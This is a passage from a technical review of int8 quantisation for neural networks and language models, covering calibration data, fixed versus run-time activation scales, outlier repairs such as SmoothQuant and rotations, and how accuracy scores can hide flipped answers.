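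The 8-bit evidence for this is weak. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by 2 points, which is more than the standard deviation of 1.44. The 4-bit evidence is stronger because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. With min-max ranges, one class averaged 64.9% with a standard deviation of 3.05 points, or about 30 images, while the overall score had a standard deviation of 1.06 points.

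The number of calibration images made little difference. A 6-bit MobileNetV2 calibrated on one image averaged 70.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points. With 32 images, it averaged 70.2% and the standard deviation fell to 0.06. Using up to 1,024 images brought no further improvement. Drawing half the images from one class changed overall accuracy only slightly and did not reliably improve accuracy on that class. Mixing in images of random noise lowered overall accuracy.

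Williams and Aletras tested nine language models of 6.7 to 33 billion parameters, using ten calibration sets from each of five text sources. Their two quantisation methods, GPTQ and SpQR, leave activations in floating point and use the calibration data to decide how to round 4-bit weights, rather than to choose activation ranges. Mean accuracy differed between the best and worst of the 50 sets by 0.9 to 1.6 points with GPTQ and 0.6 to 1.0 with SpQR.

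Most of that gap could be chance. Among 50 random draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart. Accuracy with GPTQ usually had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points among calibration sets from the same source, which alone would produce a gap of 0.9 to 1.8 points. The choice between news, Wikipedia and general web text seems to have added little.

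Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, tried more extreme calibration samples on six models. One set was random punctuation, and others contained questions and answers from the tests used to evaluate the models, or the same sentences translated into many languages. With 4-bit weights, OPT-6.7B did much worse after calibration on punctuation or on most languages with non-Latin scripts. Llama 1, 2 and 3, Mistral 7B and Command-R 35B were barely affected, and even calibrating on the test answers gave no significant advantage.

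At W8A8 with SmoothQuant, the differences between calibration sets were within the standard error for all six models, including OPT. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to the easier 8-bit format. They also ran a plain W8A8 conversion without calibration data, computing one scale per token at run time, and only OPT lost much accuracy.

*DuQuant* (2024) found that the choice of calibration set made little difference for LLaMA2-7B, and argues that outliers depend more on a model's layers than on the data. This could explain why the samples matter so little for newer models. If nearly any text triggers a model's largest value, changing the samples will have little effect on its min-max range.

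### Newer tests of the claim

Calibration data appear to matter mainly at very low precision. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) added training questions from several benchmarks to general calibration text and quantised the weights of six models. At 2 bits, one method's mean accuracy on ten tasks rose by 1.83 points. At 4 bits, the four methods with comparable results changed by between −0.08 and +0.01 points. In a follow-up test, about 90% of the 2-bit gain remained even when the samples marked wrong answers as correct, so the benefit came mostly from the type of text.

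*DualQuant* (2026) reports that, at 8 bits, a method that uses no calibration data performed about as well as SmoothQuant, which does. Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of 7.53 without calibration data and 7.55 with SmoothQuant. Both methods used MXINT8, in which small blocks of values share a scale, so the result is weak evidence about per-tensor ranges. But another method without calibration raised Qwen3-0.6B's perplexity from 18.14 to 47.87 in the same 8-bit format.

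Most research on language models now avoids the hardest calibration problem, which is choosing fixed activation ranges. According to *FPTQuant* (2025), quantisation papers traditionally used fixed activation scales, but those on language models "almost silently started assuming" scales computed at run time. Calibration data may then guide the rounding of weights or set SmoothQuant's factors, but they don't set activation ranges. A finding from such work that calibration data hardly matter may therefore not hold for full-integer conversion, which fixes those ranges in advance.

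In *Calibration Bets on the Past*, Ye and Wanjiku (2026) tested fixed activation ranges on 560 small models they had trained to predict which American shares would be most volatile over the next five days. The models covered seven designs, including three Transformers. The researchers set each model's ranges from 1,024 samples of one year's market data and kept them unchanged throughout the following year. The test years ran from 2018 to 2025.

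With 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), six of the seven designs lost at most 0.0007 in the rank correlation between predicted and actual volatility. Computing the scales at run time changed the result by less than 0.001 for six designs. TimeMixer, the only model with a visible 8-bit loss, did better with run-time scales, but it is not a Transformer.

At 4 bits, quantising with min-max ranges removed 11–62% of the predictive signal in the affected designs. Percentile ranges recovered 53–94% of that loss in the four worst cases. They lost part of their advantage to clipping when share prices diverged more widely than in the calibration year. Representative calibration samples should prevent this kind of clipping.

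These results suggest that a year-old 8-bit range can be good enough, but the Transformers had only two layers and at most 256 channels. Ye and Wanjiku also left normalisation in floating point and converted only the inputs to matrix multiplications, so they never tested a residual stream in int8. No comparable test seems to exist for a full-integer language model with large spikes.

### Fixed and run-time scales

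The choice between fixed and run-time scales involves both when the software sets a scale and how many tokens share it.

| Activation scale | Value beyond the calibrated range | Tokens that lose precision to a spike in one token | Tokens that lose precision to an outlier channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, per tensor | Clipped | All tokens in every input | All |
| Run-time, per tensor | Covered | All tokens processed together | All |
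| Run-time, per token | Covered | Only that token | All |

The first row applies when the fixed range covers the spike. A narrower range would reduce the rounding error on the other tokens but clip the spike, unless a repair such as a fixed prefix of tokens has already dealt with it.

In 2020, Wu and colleagues judged that only per-tensor scales were practical for activations, because computing scales during inference slows the model down. But per-token scales computed during inference have since become the standard for serving int8 language models, according to *Quantamination* (2026).

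Per-token scales can cope well with spikes, even in Qwen3-32B, whose activations peak above 35,000. *What Broke & Why* (2026) converted this model to W8A8 with per-token run-time scales and measured a KL divergence of 0.0055 from the 16-bit version, below the paper's acceptance limit of 0.05.

Per-token scales do little about outlier channels, which is why OPT remained damaged in Paglieri and colleagues' per-token test. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) measured how unevenly activation size was distributed across channels in each layer of a language model. In most layers, the variance of the channel sizes correlated with quantisation error at over 0.97. The exceptions were a few layers, mainly early and late down-projections, where huge values in certain tokens caused much of the error. Per-token scales do help in those layers.

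*Quantamination* notes that the int8 modes of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch still compute one run-time scale for a whole tensor, rather than one per token, and that tensor can contain several users' inputs. An activation spike of 600 from one user's text would then give everyone else's activations in that batch a step of about 4.7. The same question could get different answers depending on the other inputs in its batch, and the paper treats this as a way for data to leak between users. A fixed scale avoids the problem because other inputs cannot change it.

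For some models the choice hardly matters. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the vision Transformer ViT-B/16 to classify photographs of chilli leaves as healthy, slightly diseased or severely diseased. The 760 test images came from two villages and three phone models that were absent from the training data.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Fewer correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 95.13 | | |
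| Run-time scales | 94.34 | −0.79 | 6 |
| Fixed scales | 94.61 | −0.52 | 4 |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the two-image difference between the int8 versions to noise. They calibrated the fixed scales on 1,000 training images from one village, balanced across the three classes. The resulting ranges still worked well enough for the new villages and cameras.

Both versions converted only the linear layers. LayerNorm stayed in floating point because the software had no suitable integer operations for it. The same type of model lost 61 points on ImageNet in Lin and colleagues' test, which also converted the inputs to LayerNorm to int8. ImageNet is a much harder task, but for this type of model, the choice of tensors to convert probably matters far more than whether their scales are fixed.

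Kumar and colleagues chose run-time scales because these scales need no calibration data. Their speed test could not measure how much time fixed scales might save, because Apple's software converted both versions to the same weight-only format. That format took 7.21 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.18 for the original.

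## Repairs and their costs

Most int8 failures start when an extreme value shares a scale with ordinary ones, so most repairs deal with that value. They store it more precisely, give it a separate scale, shift part of it into the weights, spread it over many channels, or stop it from appearing in the user's text. Retraining with simulated rounding changes the model instead. Engineers can apply all of these repairs to a finished model, but attention gates and new kinds of normalisation must be in place during pretraining.

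### Higher precision for the outliers

Software can split a linear layer's sum over its input channels in two. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, put every channel that contains a value larger than 6 in magnitude into a set O. The GPU multiplies these channels in 16-bit floating point and the rest in int8, then adds the results:

y ≈ Σ_{j∈O} xⱼwⱼ + s_x · s_w · Σ_{j∉O} q_x,ⱼ · q_w,ⱼ

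Keeping the outlier channels in 16 bits and the rest in int8 means that the int8 scales, one per token and one per output channel, no longer have to cover the outliers. In a model with 13 billion parameters, using int8 for every channel with the same kind of scales raised perplexity from 12.45 to 16.48. Keeping the outlier channels in 16 bits brought it back to 12.45. Models up to that size had at most seven such channels, so this added only about 0.1% to memory use.

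LLM.int8() halves memory use but doesn't reliably save time. Xiao and colleagues timed a batch of four texts on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. With 256 tokens per text, OPT-13B took 153 milliseconds in 16-bit form and 237 with LLM.int8(). With OPT-30B and 512 tokens, the two versions took almost the same time. The method also can't run on an integer-only chip.

Engineers can also decide in advance which tensors get 16 bits. Bondarenko and colleagues recovered most of BERT-base's accuracy by using 16 bits for 36 of its 161 activations. LiteRT's W8A16 mode (also called 16x8) uses 16-bit integers for activations throughout the model, which gives steps about 256 times finer than int8 over the same range. In the earlier example of a residual stream with a spike of 2,000, int8 rounded nearly all the ordinary values to zero. A symmetric 16-bit scale has a step of 0.061 and represents those values with a signal-to-noise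 ratio of 35 dB.

Even 16 bits may not be enough for some models. The largest activation in Gemma 3 27B was 696,320, and covering that range with 16-bit integers would require a step of 21.

Activations stored in 16 bits take up twice the memory of 8-bit ones, and their products are larger too. About 516 products of the largest possible size would overflow a 32-bit running sum, so long sums may need more than 32 bits. This could partly explain why Google describes the mode as noticeably slower.

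### Separate scales for groups of channels

Per-group quantisation gives each group g of input channels its own activation scale:

y ≈ s_w · Σ_g s_x,g · Σ_{i∈g} q_x,ᵢ · q_w,ᵢ

The sum over each group of channels needs its own rescaling. A layer with 4,096 input channels in groups of 128 needs 32 rescaled sums for every output number. Bondarenko and colleagues used three sorted groups for BERT, which need only three rescaled sums per output number.

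A chip without per-group routines could run such a layer as three smaller layers, each with a single activation scale, and add their outputs. A full-integer chip would round each of the three outputs before adding them, which would bring back a little error.

Wei and colleagues later compared several repairs on BERT-base with static int8 activations. The average GLUE score was 83.8 in floating point, 79.5 with min-max ranges and 82.5 with groups. Their min-max version scored 89.0 on QNLI, compared with 52.3 for the 2021 conversion by Bondarenko and colleagues. Wei and colleagues probably rounded fewer tensors, which would have left less damage for the groups to repair.

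Smaller groups improve accuracy but need more stored scales and more complex routines. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off at 4 bits only. The perplexity of Llama 2 7B was 5.47 before quantisation, 6.10 without groups, 5.93 with groups of 128 and 5.88 with groups of 64. Groups can also isolate extreme weights, as they did in LLaMA3-70B.

### Moving the difficulty into the weights

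SmoothQuant divides each activation channel j by a factor sⱼ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor:

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

Here max|Xⱼ| is the channel's largest absolute activation in a calibration sample, and max|Wⱼ| is its largest absolute weight. The migration strength α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the quantisation difficulty moves into the weights.

Suppose a layer has two input channels whose activations reach 1 and 100, while the weights for both reach 0.25. With α = 0.5, the factors are √(1/0.25) = 2 and √(100/0.25) = 20. A token with activations of 0.8 and 100 and weights of 0.25 and −0.2 gives

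0.8 × 0.25 + 100 × (−0.2) = −19.8

After the change, the activations are 0.4 and 5, and the weights are 0.5 and −4:

0.4 × 0.5 + 5 × (−4) = −19.8

The output is the same in exact arithmetic, but the int8 levels available to the first channel differ greatly. The values in the table are based on one symmetric scale for the activations and one for the weights.

| Version | Largest activations | Largest weights | Levels for channel 1's activations | Levels for channel 1's weights |
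|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 100 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 3 | 255 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.5 and 5 | 0.5 and 5 | 27 | 27 |
| α = 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 25 | 255 | 3 |

With α = 1, the problem moves to the weights. A separate scale for each output channel wouldn't solve it, because the enlarged weights form a column that crosses every output channel, like the walls in LLaMA3-70B. With α = 0.5, the 100-to-1 imbalance in the activations becomes a 10-to-1 imbalance in both the activations and the weights, which int8 handles much better.

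The best strength, α, depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues found that the method worked well on OPT-175B only with α between 0.4 and 0.6. They used 0.75 for GLM-130B and between 0.8 and 0.9 for Llama 2. They chose the value with a quick search on sample text.

With SmoothQuant and static per-tensor scales, OPT-175B averaged 66.8% on seven tasks, compared with 66.9% in 16-bit form and 35.5% under plain W8A8. SmoothQuant adds no operations at run time, because software can build its division of the activations into the gains of the preceding normalisation before deployment. It reduced OPT-13B's time on the same batch from 153 milliseconds in 16-bit form to 112. For a 530-billion-parameter model, it reduced the number of GPUs from 16 to 8 at a similar speed.

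### Shifting channels before scaling them

Scaling treats a channel as if its values were centred on zero, but many outlier channels are not. In one layer of OPT-66B, Wei and colleagues found a channel whose values all lay between −97 and −58, and another that ran from about 6 to 43. Each spans about 40, yet a single range that covers both has to span 140. Their method, Outlier Suppression+, first subtracts each channel's midpoint:

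zⱼ = (max Xⱼ + min Xⱼ) / 2

Subtracting z from the activations X reduces the tensor's range from 140 to about 40. Adding zW to the next layer's bias b cancels the effect of the subtraction, since XW + b = (X − z)W + (zW + b). The method then scales down only the channels that still exceed a threshold t, which it chooses by measuring the error in the layer's output. In the OPT-66B example, t is 5 and the final range is 10, so the int8 step falls from 0.55 to 0.04.

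In the BERT-base comparison, this raised the average from 79.5 to 83.5, against 83.8 in floating point. OPT-175B averaged 71.0% on eight tasks after conversion, compared with 71.1% before. Finding the shifts and scales for OPT-175B took about 20 minutes.

In models like OPT, the shift adds no computation at run time because software can subtract z from LayerNorm's learned offset. BERT needs an extra multiplication and addition on the residual path, because its normalised vector also feeds the residual sum. RMSNorm has no offset, so a Llama model would need a separate subtraction.

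### Spreading an outlier over all channels

A rotation mixes the channels of a vector without changing its length. Rotation methods for quantisation usually use a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 apart from a common factor. With four channels, it is

H = ½ ×
[ 1  1  1  1 ]
[ 1 −1  1 −1 ]
[ 1  1 −1 −1 ]
[ 1 −1 −1  1 ]

This matrix turns the vector (60, 1, −1, 2) into (31, 28, 30, 31). The largest value is about half as big, and all four channels are of similar size. With d channels, a single outlier of size M contributes M/√d to each. In a vector of 4,096 channels, an outlier of 600 therefore contributes about 9.4 to each. If the other values have a standard deviation of 1, the int8 step for that token falls from 4.7 to about 0.1.

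The next layer undoes the rotation. Since H times its transpose is the identity matrix, xW = (xH)(HᵀW), and software can store HᵀW in place of W. The preceding layers can likewise store weights that produce xH directly. Most of the rotation therefore adds no work at run time.

Normalisation lies between these layers, so it has to give the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it. RMSNorm does this once its learned gains are moved into the next weight matrix, because it then only divides by the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm doesn't, because it also subtracts the mean. Subtracting the mean from (1, 1) gives (0, 0), which stays (0, 0) when rotated. If the two-channel Hadamard matrix rotates (1, 1) first, the result is (1.41, 0), and subtracting the mean then gives (0.71, −0.71).

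In a pre-norm model, software can move the subtraction of the mean into the preceding weights, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. BERT's post-norm design is harder to simplify because its learned gains act on the residual stream itself, so moving them into the next weight matrix would remove them from the residual path.

The input to the down-projection comes straight after a non-linear function, so no earlier weight matrix can produce it in rotated form. Ashkboos and colleagues instead rotate it at run time with a fast algorithm that takes about d log₂ d operations for d channels. For 4,096 channels, this is about 49,000 additions and subtractions, compared with 16.8 million multiplications for a full matrix.

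With int8 weights and activations and no calibration data, the rotated Llama 2 7B scored 69.65% on six tasks, compared with 69.82% in 16-bit form. Llama 2 70B scored 77.17%, compared with 77.07%. Each token had its own activation scale, which already protects Llama 2 from most of the damage, so these results don't show that int8 needs rotation. The paper's speed measurements cover only 4-bit arithmetic.

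Rotation makes a much larger difference at 4 bits. With all weights and activations in 4 bits, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 83.12 under SmoothQuant and 6.10 under QuaRot. The choice of rotation also matters more at this precision. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations on a 4-bit version of the same model, and accuracy was 13 points higher with the best than with the worst. They therefore train the rotation matrix while keeping the model's weights fixed, which takes about 25 minutes for Llama 2 7B and 3.5 hours for Llama 2 70B.

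One of their versions uses only rotations that software can merge into the weights. With this version, LLaMA3-8B scored 68.6% using 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, compared with 69.6% before quantisation. *CodeQuant* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that mixture-of-experts models can also use merged rotations if the router and all the experts share the same one. The paper mainly covers 4-bit quantisation, where it finds that rotation still leaves some errors.

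### Keeping spikes out of the user's text

Rotation spreads a spike over the channels of one token but can't move any of it to other tokens. *PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the input to an early down-projection in Llama 2 7B. Rotation reduced the largest value from over 1,500 to about 15, but this was still hundreds of times larger than the values of ordinary tokens, and a static per-tensor scale would have to cover both the spike and the ordinary values.

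A fixed prefix deals with this by giving the attention heads a sink before the user's text begins. In a language model that generates text, earlier tokens affect later ones only through their keys and values, which the software stores in a cache. Engineers can run a few chosen tokens through the original model once, store their keys and values, and place them before every input. The heads direct their spare attention to these stored tokens, and the user's first token, which is no longer first in the sequence, stops developing a spike.

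For the prefix, Chen and colleagues choose the tokens that most often produce extreme values. The prefix for Llama 2 7B is a full stop, a newline and the start marker, while LLaMA3-8B needs only the start marker. The search took 12 seconds for Llama 2 7B.

*Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a slower method called CushionCache. At each step, it tries every token in the vocabulary and adds the one that most reduces the quantisation error to a prefix. It stops when a new token no longer halves the error, then fine-tunes the prefix's stored keys and values. On four GPUs, this took 6 hours for Llama 2 7B and almost 16 for LLaMA3-8B.

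These int8 experiments are the best available test of static per-tensor scales on these models. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks with 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8).

| Model | 16-bit (%) | Static scales (%) | Static, with SmoothQuant (%) | Static, with prefix (%) | Per-token scales, no prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.63 | 36.37 | 36.32 | 64.47 | 65.43 |
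| LLaMA3-8B | 68.83 | 35.86 | 36.22 | 67.85 | 68.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.14 | 48.83 | 37.45 | 67.75 | 68.90 |
| OPT-6.7B | 60.50 | 57.94 | 60.61 | 59.85 | 59.48 |
| BLOOM-7B | 56.20 | 55.87 | 55.96 | 55.91 | 56.55 |

SmoothQuant fully repaired OPT but did not help the two Llama models and made Mistral worse. This fits the kinds of outlier in each family. OPT has outlier channels at the inputs to its attention and feed-forward blocks, the tensors SmoothQuant adjusts by default. In the other three models, the worst values are spikes at the down-projection, which SmoothQuant does not adjust unless an engineer extends it.

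With plain static quantisation, OPT-6.7B lost less than three points in Son and colleagues' test but over 22 in Xiao and colleagues' test. Son and colleagues used a free zero-point and finer weight scales. The zero-point probably helped, because OPT's outliers often lie far from zero on only one side. In Dettmers and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, a free zero-point reduced the perplexity of per-tensor int8 from 19.08 to 13.94.

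The prefix adds almost no running time. On one GPU, LLaMA3-8B took 48.7 milliseconds per generated token with static scales, 48.9 with static scales and the prefix, and 51.8 with per-token scales. Using the prefix on a GPU is therefore only about 6% faster than using per-token scales, which are simpler and more accurate. The prefix is most useful on hardware that supports only static scales.

### Letting the model adapt

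Quantisation-aware training (QAT) rounds the weights and activations during training, so the model learns to work with the rounding errors. The rounding function is flat between its jumps, which would make almost every gradient zero. Training software therefore rounds the numbers when it computes the model's output but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradients.

Dhahri and Urban (2025), in *Quant-Trim in Practice*, introduce the rounding gradually. For a number x with quantised version x̂, the model uses

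x̃ = x + λ(x̂ − x)

where λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Their method also clips the largest weights every few epochs to keep the scales small. On one edge accelerator, a ResNet-50 image classifier trained this way scored 65.1%, compared with 62.7% after ordinary training. But the two models were about as far apart in floating point, at 64.6% and 62.3%, and neither lost accuracy on the chip. A better sign of robustness is that the mean squared difference between the chip's raw outputs and the 32-bit ones fell from 0.021 to 0.016.

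Quantisation-aware training (QAT) takes a lot of memory for large models. In 32-bit training with Adam, each parameter needs 16 bytes: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB before counting activations, while its int8 version takes up 7 GB. The developer also needs suitable training data.

Quantisation-aware training (QAT) does not always beat repairs that take less compute. In Liu and colleagues' test with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, an earlier QAT method, LLM-QAT, scored 67.2% on LLaMA3-8B, while their merged rotations scored 68.6%. After training, though, a QAT model adds no operations at run time and can use an ordinary int8 file.

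### How close repaired models come to the original

With per-token scales, W8A8 language models now come very close to their originals. Quantisation with these scales and SmoothQuant raised the perplexity of Llama 2 70B from 3.32 to 3.36 and that of Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, from 3.84 to 3.89. Son and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B scored 61.88% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 62.13% in 16-bit form. More recently, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found only a small shift in the output probabilities of Qwen3-32B, and openPangu-Embedded-7B kept its score on a programming test.

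Static per-tensor scales still reduce accuracy more after repair. With SmoothQuant and a prefix, LLaMA3-8B lost 1.8 points on the seven tasks and 3.1 on MMLU, while Llama 2 7B lost 1.0 and 3.2 points respectively. Testing on easier tasks can therefore make a repair look more complete than it is.

Much of the newer research on repairs targets 4-bit quantisation, where the losses are larger. For example, with 4-bit weights and activations, Llama 2 7B lost about 4 points with QuaRot and 2 with PrefixQuant. Such results are a poor guide to which repairs an int8 model needs.

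### What a full-integer device can run

According to Dhahri and Urban, many NPUs require static int8 for both weights and activations, and not all support the side branches or built-in rescaling that some outlier repairs rely on. Repairs that change only stored numbers are the most likely to run on such chips.

| Repair | What changes in the deployed model | Can an integer-only chip run it? |
|---|---|---|
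| LLM.int8() | A 16-bit floating-point branch | No |
| 16-bit activations | Wider integer arithmetic | Only if the chip supports it |
| Per-group activation scales | Several rescaled sums per output | Only with special routines or split layers |
| SmoothQuant, Outlier Suppression+ | Stored weights, gains and biases | Yes, if no extra operations are needed |
| Merged rotation | Stored weights | Yes, in pre-norm models |
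| Run-time rotation | An extra operation before some layers | Possibly, but it comes too late |
| Fixed prefix | Stored keys and values | Probably, in text generators |
| QAT | Stored weights and scales | Yes |

Run-time rotation comes too late in a full-integer model, which rounds the activations to int8 before it can rotate them. The rotation would spread out the outlier but could not recover the small values lost to rounding.

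A repair that runs on the chip may still leave the worst problem, which is the extreme values in the residual sum. In a pre-norm model, SmoothQuant changes the vector after normalisation, so those values are still there when full-integer conversion rounds the sum. A merged rotation changes the residual stream itself. With 4,096 channels, it would reduce the spike of 2,000 to about 31 per channel and leave the ordinary values with an SQNR of about 22 dB. A prefix would do even better because it would keep the spike out of the tokens that the chip processes. However, the chip would have to store the prefix's keys and values as integers, whereas Chen and colleagues keep them in full precision.

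No one seems to have tested either repair in a full-integer language model. Ashkboos and colleagues list quantising the residual stream as future work. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who combined a prefix with rotation, fine-tuning and static per-tensor scales for 8-bit activations. Even with 4-bit weights, LLaMA3-8B averaged 72.46% on five tasks, compared with 72.71% at 16 bits. But this version used run-time rotation and left other operations in floating point.

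BERT has fewer options. Its post-norm design prevents a simple merged rotation, and Son and colleagues designed their prefix only for models that generate text. Extra bits or separate scales for the residual sums would help if the chip supports them. Otherwise, QAT is the option with the best evidence, since Kim and colleagues' integer-only RoBERTa-base kept its accuracy after fine-tuning, at least in simulation.

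## What an unchanged accuracy score can hide

With a suitable repair, an int8 language model often scores within a percentage point of the original. But accuracy measures only how many answers are right, so two models can have the same score while answering different questions correctly. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, conversion turns 40 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point, although 70 answers (7%) have changed.

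Each of these changes is a flip. If L is the share of items that turn wrong and G the share that turn right, then

change in accuracy = G − L

flips = G + L

Many answers can therefore flip even when accuracy barely changes. A reader who has both the change in accuracy and the flip rate can calculate L and G. In the example, L is (7 + 1)/2 = 4% and G is (7 − 1)/2 = 3%.

### Flips in language models

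Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed using flips to evaluate compressed language models. They converted the chat versions of Llama 2 and of Yi, another family of open models, and compared each copy with its original. The table gives their results for three 8-bit schemes on MMLU, where each question has four options. Each entry shows the change in accuracy in points, then the percentage of answers that flipped.

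| Model | 16-bit accuracy (%) | LLM.int8() | SmoothQuant, W8A8 | GPTQ, W8A16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.21 | −0.30 / 4.15 | −2.36 / 13.62 | +0.08 / 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.54 | −0.10 / 3.35 | −1.34 / 8.65 | +0.07 / 0.43 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.17 | −0.55 / 3.32 | −0.24 / 3.73 | −0.01 / 0.26 |
| Yi 6B | 62.95 | 0.00 / 3.62 | Not given | +0.15 / 1.40 |
| Yi 34B | 74.89 | +0.05 / 2.51 | Not given | +0.03 / 1.05 |

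LLM.int8() changed accuracy by at most 0.55 points, yet 2.5% to 4.2% of answers switched between right and wrong. In Llama 2 7B, 2.2% of all answers turned wrong and 1.9% turned right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another raises that model's total from 4.15% to 6.44%.

Rounding the activations probably causes most of the flips, since GPTQ, which leaves them at 16 bits, flipped at most 1.4% of answers. But GPTQ also compensates for errors in the weights and uses finer weight scales, which may explain part of the difference. SmoothQuant's high flip rates may partly reflect a poor setting, because Dutta and colleagues left its smoothing strength at 0.5, well below the values Xiao and colleagues chose for Llama 2.

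SmoothQuant seems to have failed outright on the Yi models. The paper's main results omit this combination, but another table shows that SmoothQuant changed 36.4% of Yi 34B's right answers and 55.2% of its wrong ones. Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, accuracy would have fallen by 13 points.

Gains nearly match losses, even though a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one in three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin between the probabilities of the model's top two options. In Llama 2 7B the margin averaged 0.72 when the answer was right and 0.49 when it was wrong, so a small quantisation error changes wrong answers more easily. LLM.int8() changed 7.9% of this model's wrong answers and 4.7% of its right ones. About 46% of the changed wrong answers became right, probably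 because the correct option was often a close second.

Harder tasks produce more flips, as expected if the model's margins are narrower on them. On the trivia test TriviaQA, LLM.int8() flipped about 2% of Llama 2 70B's answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it flipped 14.3%, though the score only fell from 54.6% to 54.3%. Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% on GSM8K both before and after conversion, but 12.4% of its answers flipped, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Worked solutions also leave more room for error, because one different word early on can change every later step.

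Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. It depends on the average log-probability a model gives the correct next token, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Dutta and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B. Perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 42.5%.

It is less clear whether users would notice the flips. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of 10, LLM.int8() lowered Llama 2 70B's score from 7.43 to 7.06. But the W8A16 copy's score also fell, to 7.23, even though that copy had almost no flips on MMLU. SmoothQuant raised Llama 2 13B's score from 6.52 to 6.86. Dutta and colleagues attribute the gains of smaller models to noise in the grading, and the same noise could explain much of the larger model's loss. The researchers also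 read the answers and judged the 8-bit ones worse, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They describe flips as a warning that the model's behaviour has changed, which may or may not do visible harm in use.

Newer int8 results often omit flip counts. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models by Kurtic and colleagues, in which W8A8 lowered scores by 1–3%. An average over that many evaluations is a good estimate of typical loss, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

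On small tests, flips can also make the score misleading. *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* reports that a 1-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score fell from 70.73 to 66.46 after int8 quantisation when the model answered directly, but rose from 67.07 to 70.12 in its automatic reasoning mode. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the quantised model solved seven fewer in the first mode and five more in the second. If 10% of the problems flip at random, the net change has a standard deviation of about four problems, so neither result is strong evidence of harm or benefit. Even the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score didn't change, may not have solved the same 140 problems before and after quantisation.

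### Inputs unlike the test data

Real inputs often differ from test data. A camera image may be foggy, for example, or a review may come from a different website. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, compared original and quantised models on 42 test sets with shifts like these. They counted disagreements, which are inputs that the two versions label differently, even if both labels are wrong. They tested eight convolutional and recurrent networks, but no Transformers, and converted the models with TensorFlow Lite and Apple's Core ML.

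Even on ordinary test images, an 8-bit ResNet-50 that identified animals in wildlife photographs disagreed with the original model on 326 of 8,154 images, or 4%, although both had exactly the same accuracy.

Shifted inputs often increased the disagreements. LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and its 8-bit version gave different answers on 14 of 10,000 ordinary images and on 542 foggy ones. This rise of 5.28 percentage points was the largest in the study. The 8-bit version was 0.78 points more accurate than the original on the foggy images, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

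The 8-bit version of a ResNet-20 that classified small colour photographs was 0.36 points more accurate than the original on ordinary images, but 2.67 points less accurate on images with random noise. The difference between these two changes, 3.03 points, was the largest reported.

Hu and colleagues found more disagreements on shifted data than on ordinary data in 82% of their comparisons, but TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit versions of the two networks that classified small colour photographs were a large exception. They disagreed with the originals less often on 33 of 38 shifted sets than on ordinary images. One version disagreed with its original on 514 ordinary images but on only 70 after a change in brightness. This is hard to explain, since images with altered brightness are usually close to the ordinary ones, and it weakens any general rule about shifted data.

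Margins helped to predict the disagreements here too. A simple classifier given only the gap between the top two probabilities could usually separate disagreements from other inputs. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random disagreement above a random ordinary input, ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 (guessing would give 0.5). But some confident predictions also changed. Among the small colour photographs, 226 disagreements had a margin above 0.95, all involving TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit versions. Retraining a model on its disagreements didn't reduce the total, because new disagreements replaced the old ones.

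Because these networks lack attention and LayerNorm, the percentages don't predict how a Transformer would behave. The link with margins should still hold for Transformers, since it depends only on how a classifier picks its answer. A Transformer with fixed activation scales has an additional weakness, because an unusual input can produce activations outside its calibrated ranges.

### Losses concentrated in one group

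An average also hides which groups lose accuracy. If a group makes up 5% of the test set and loses 10 points, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. The group could be a rare class, speakers of one language, or users who submit long documents. If the loss is confined to long documents or to languages other than English, a test set of short English texts would not show it at all.

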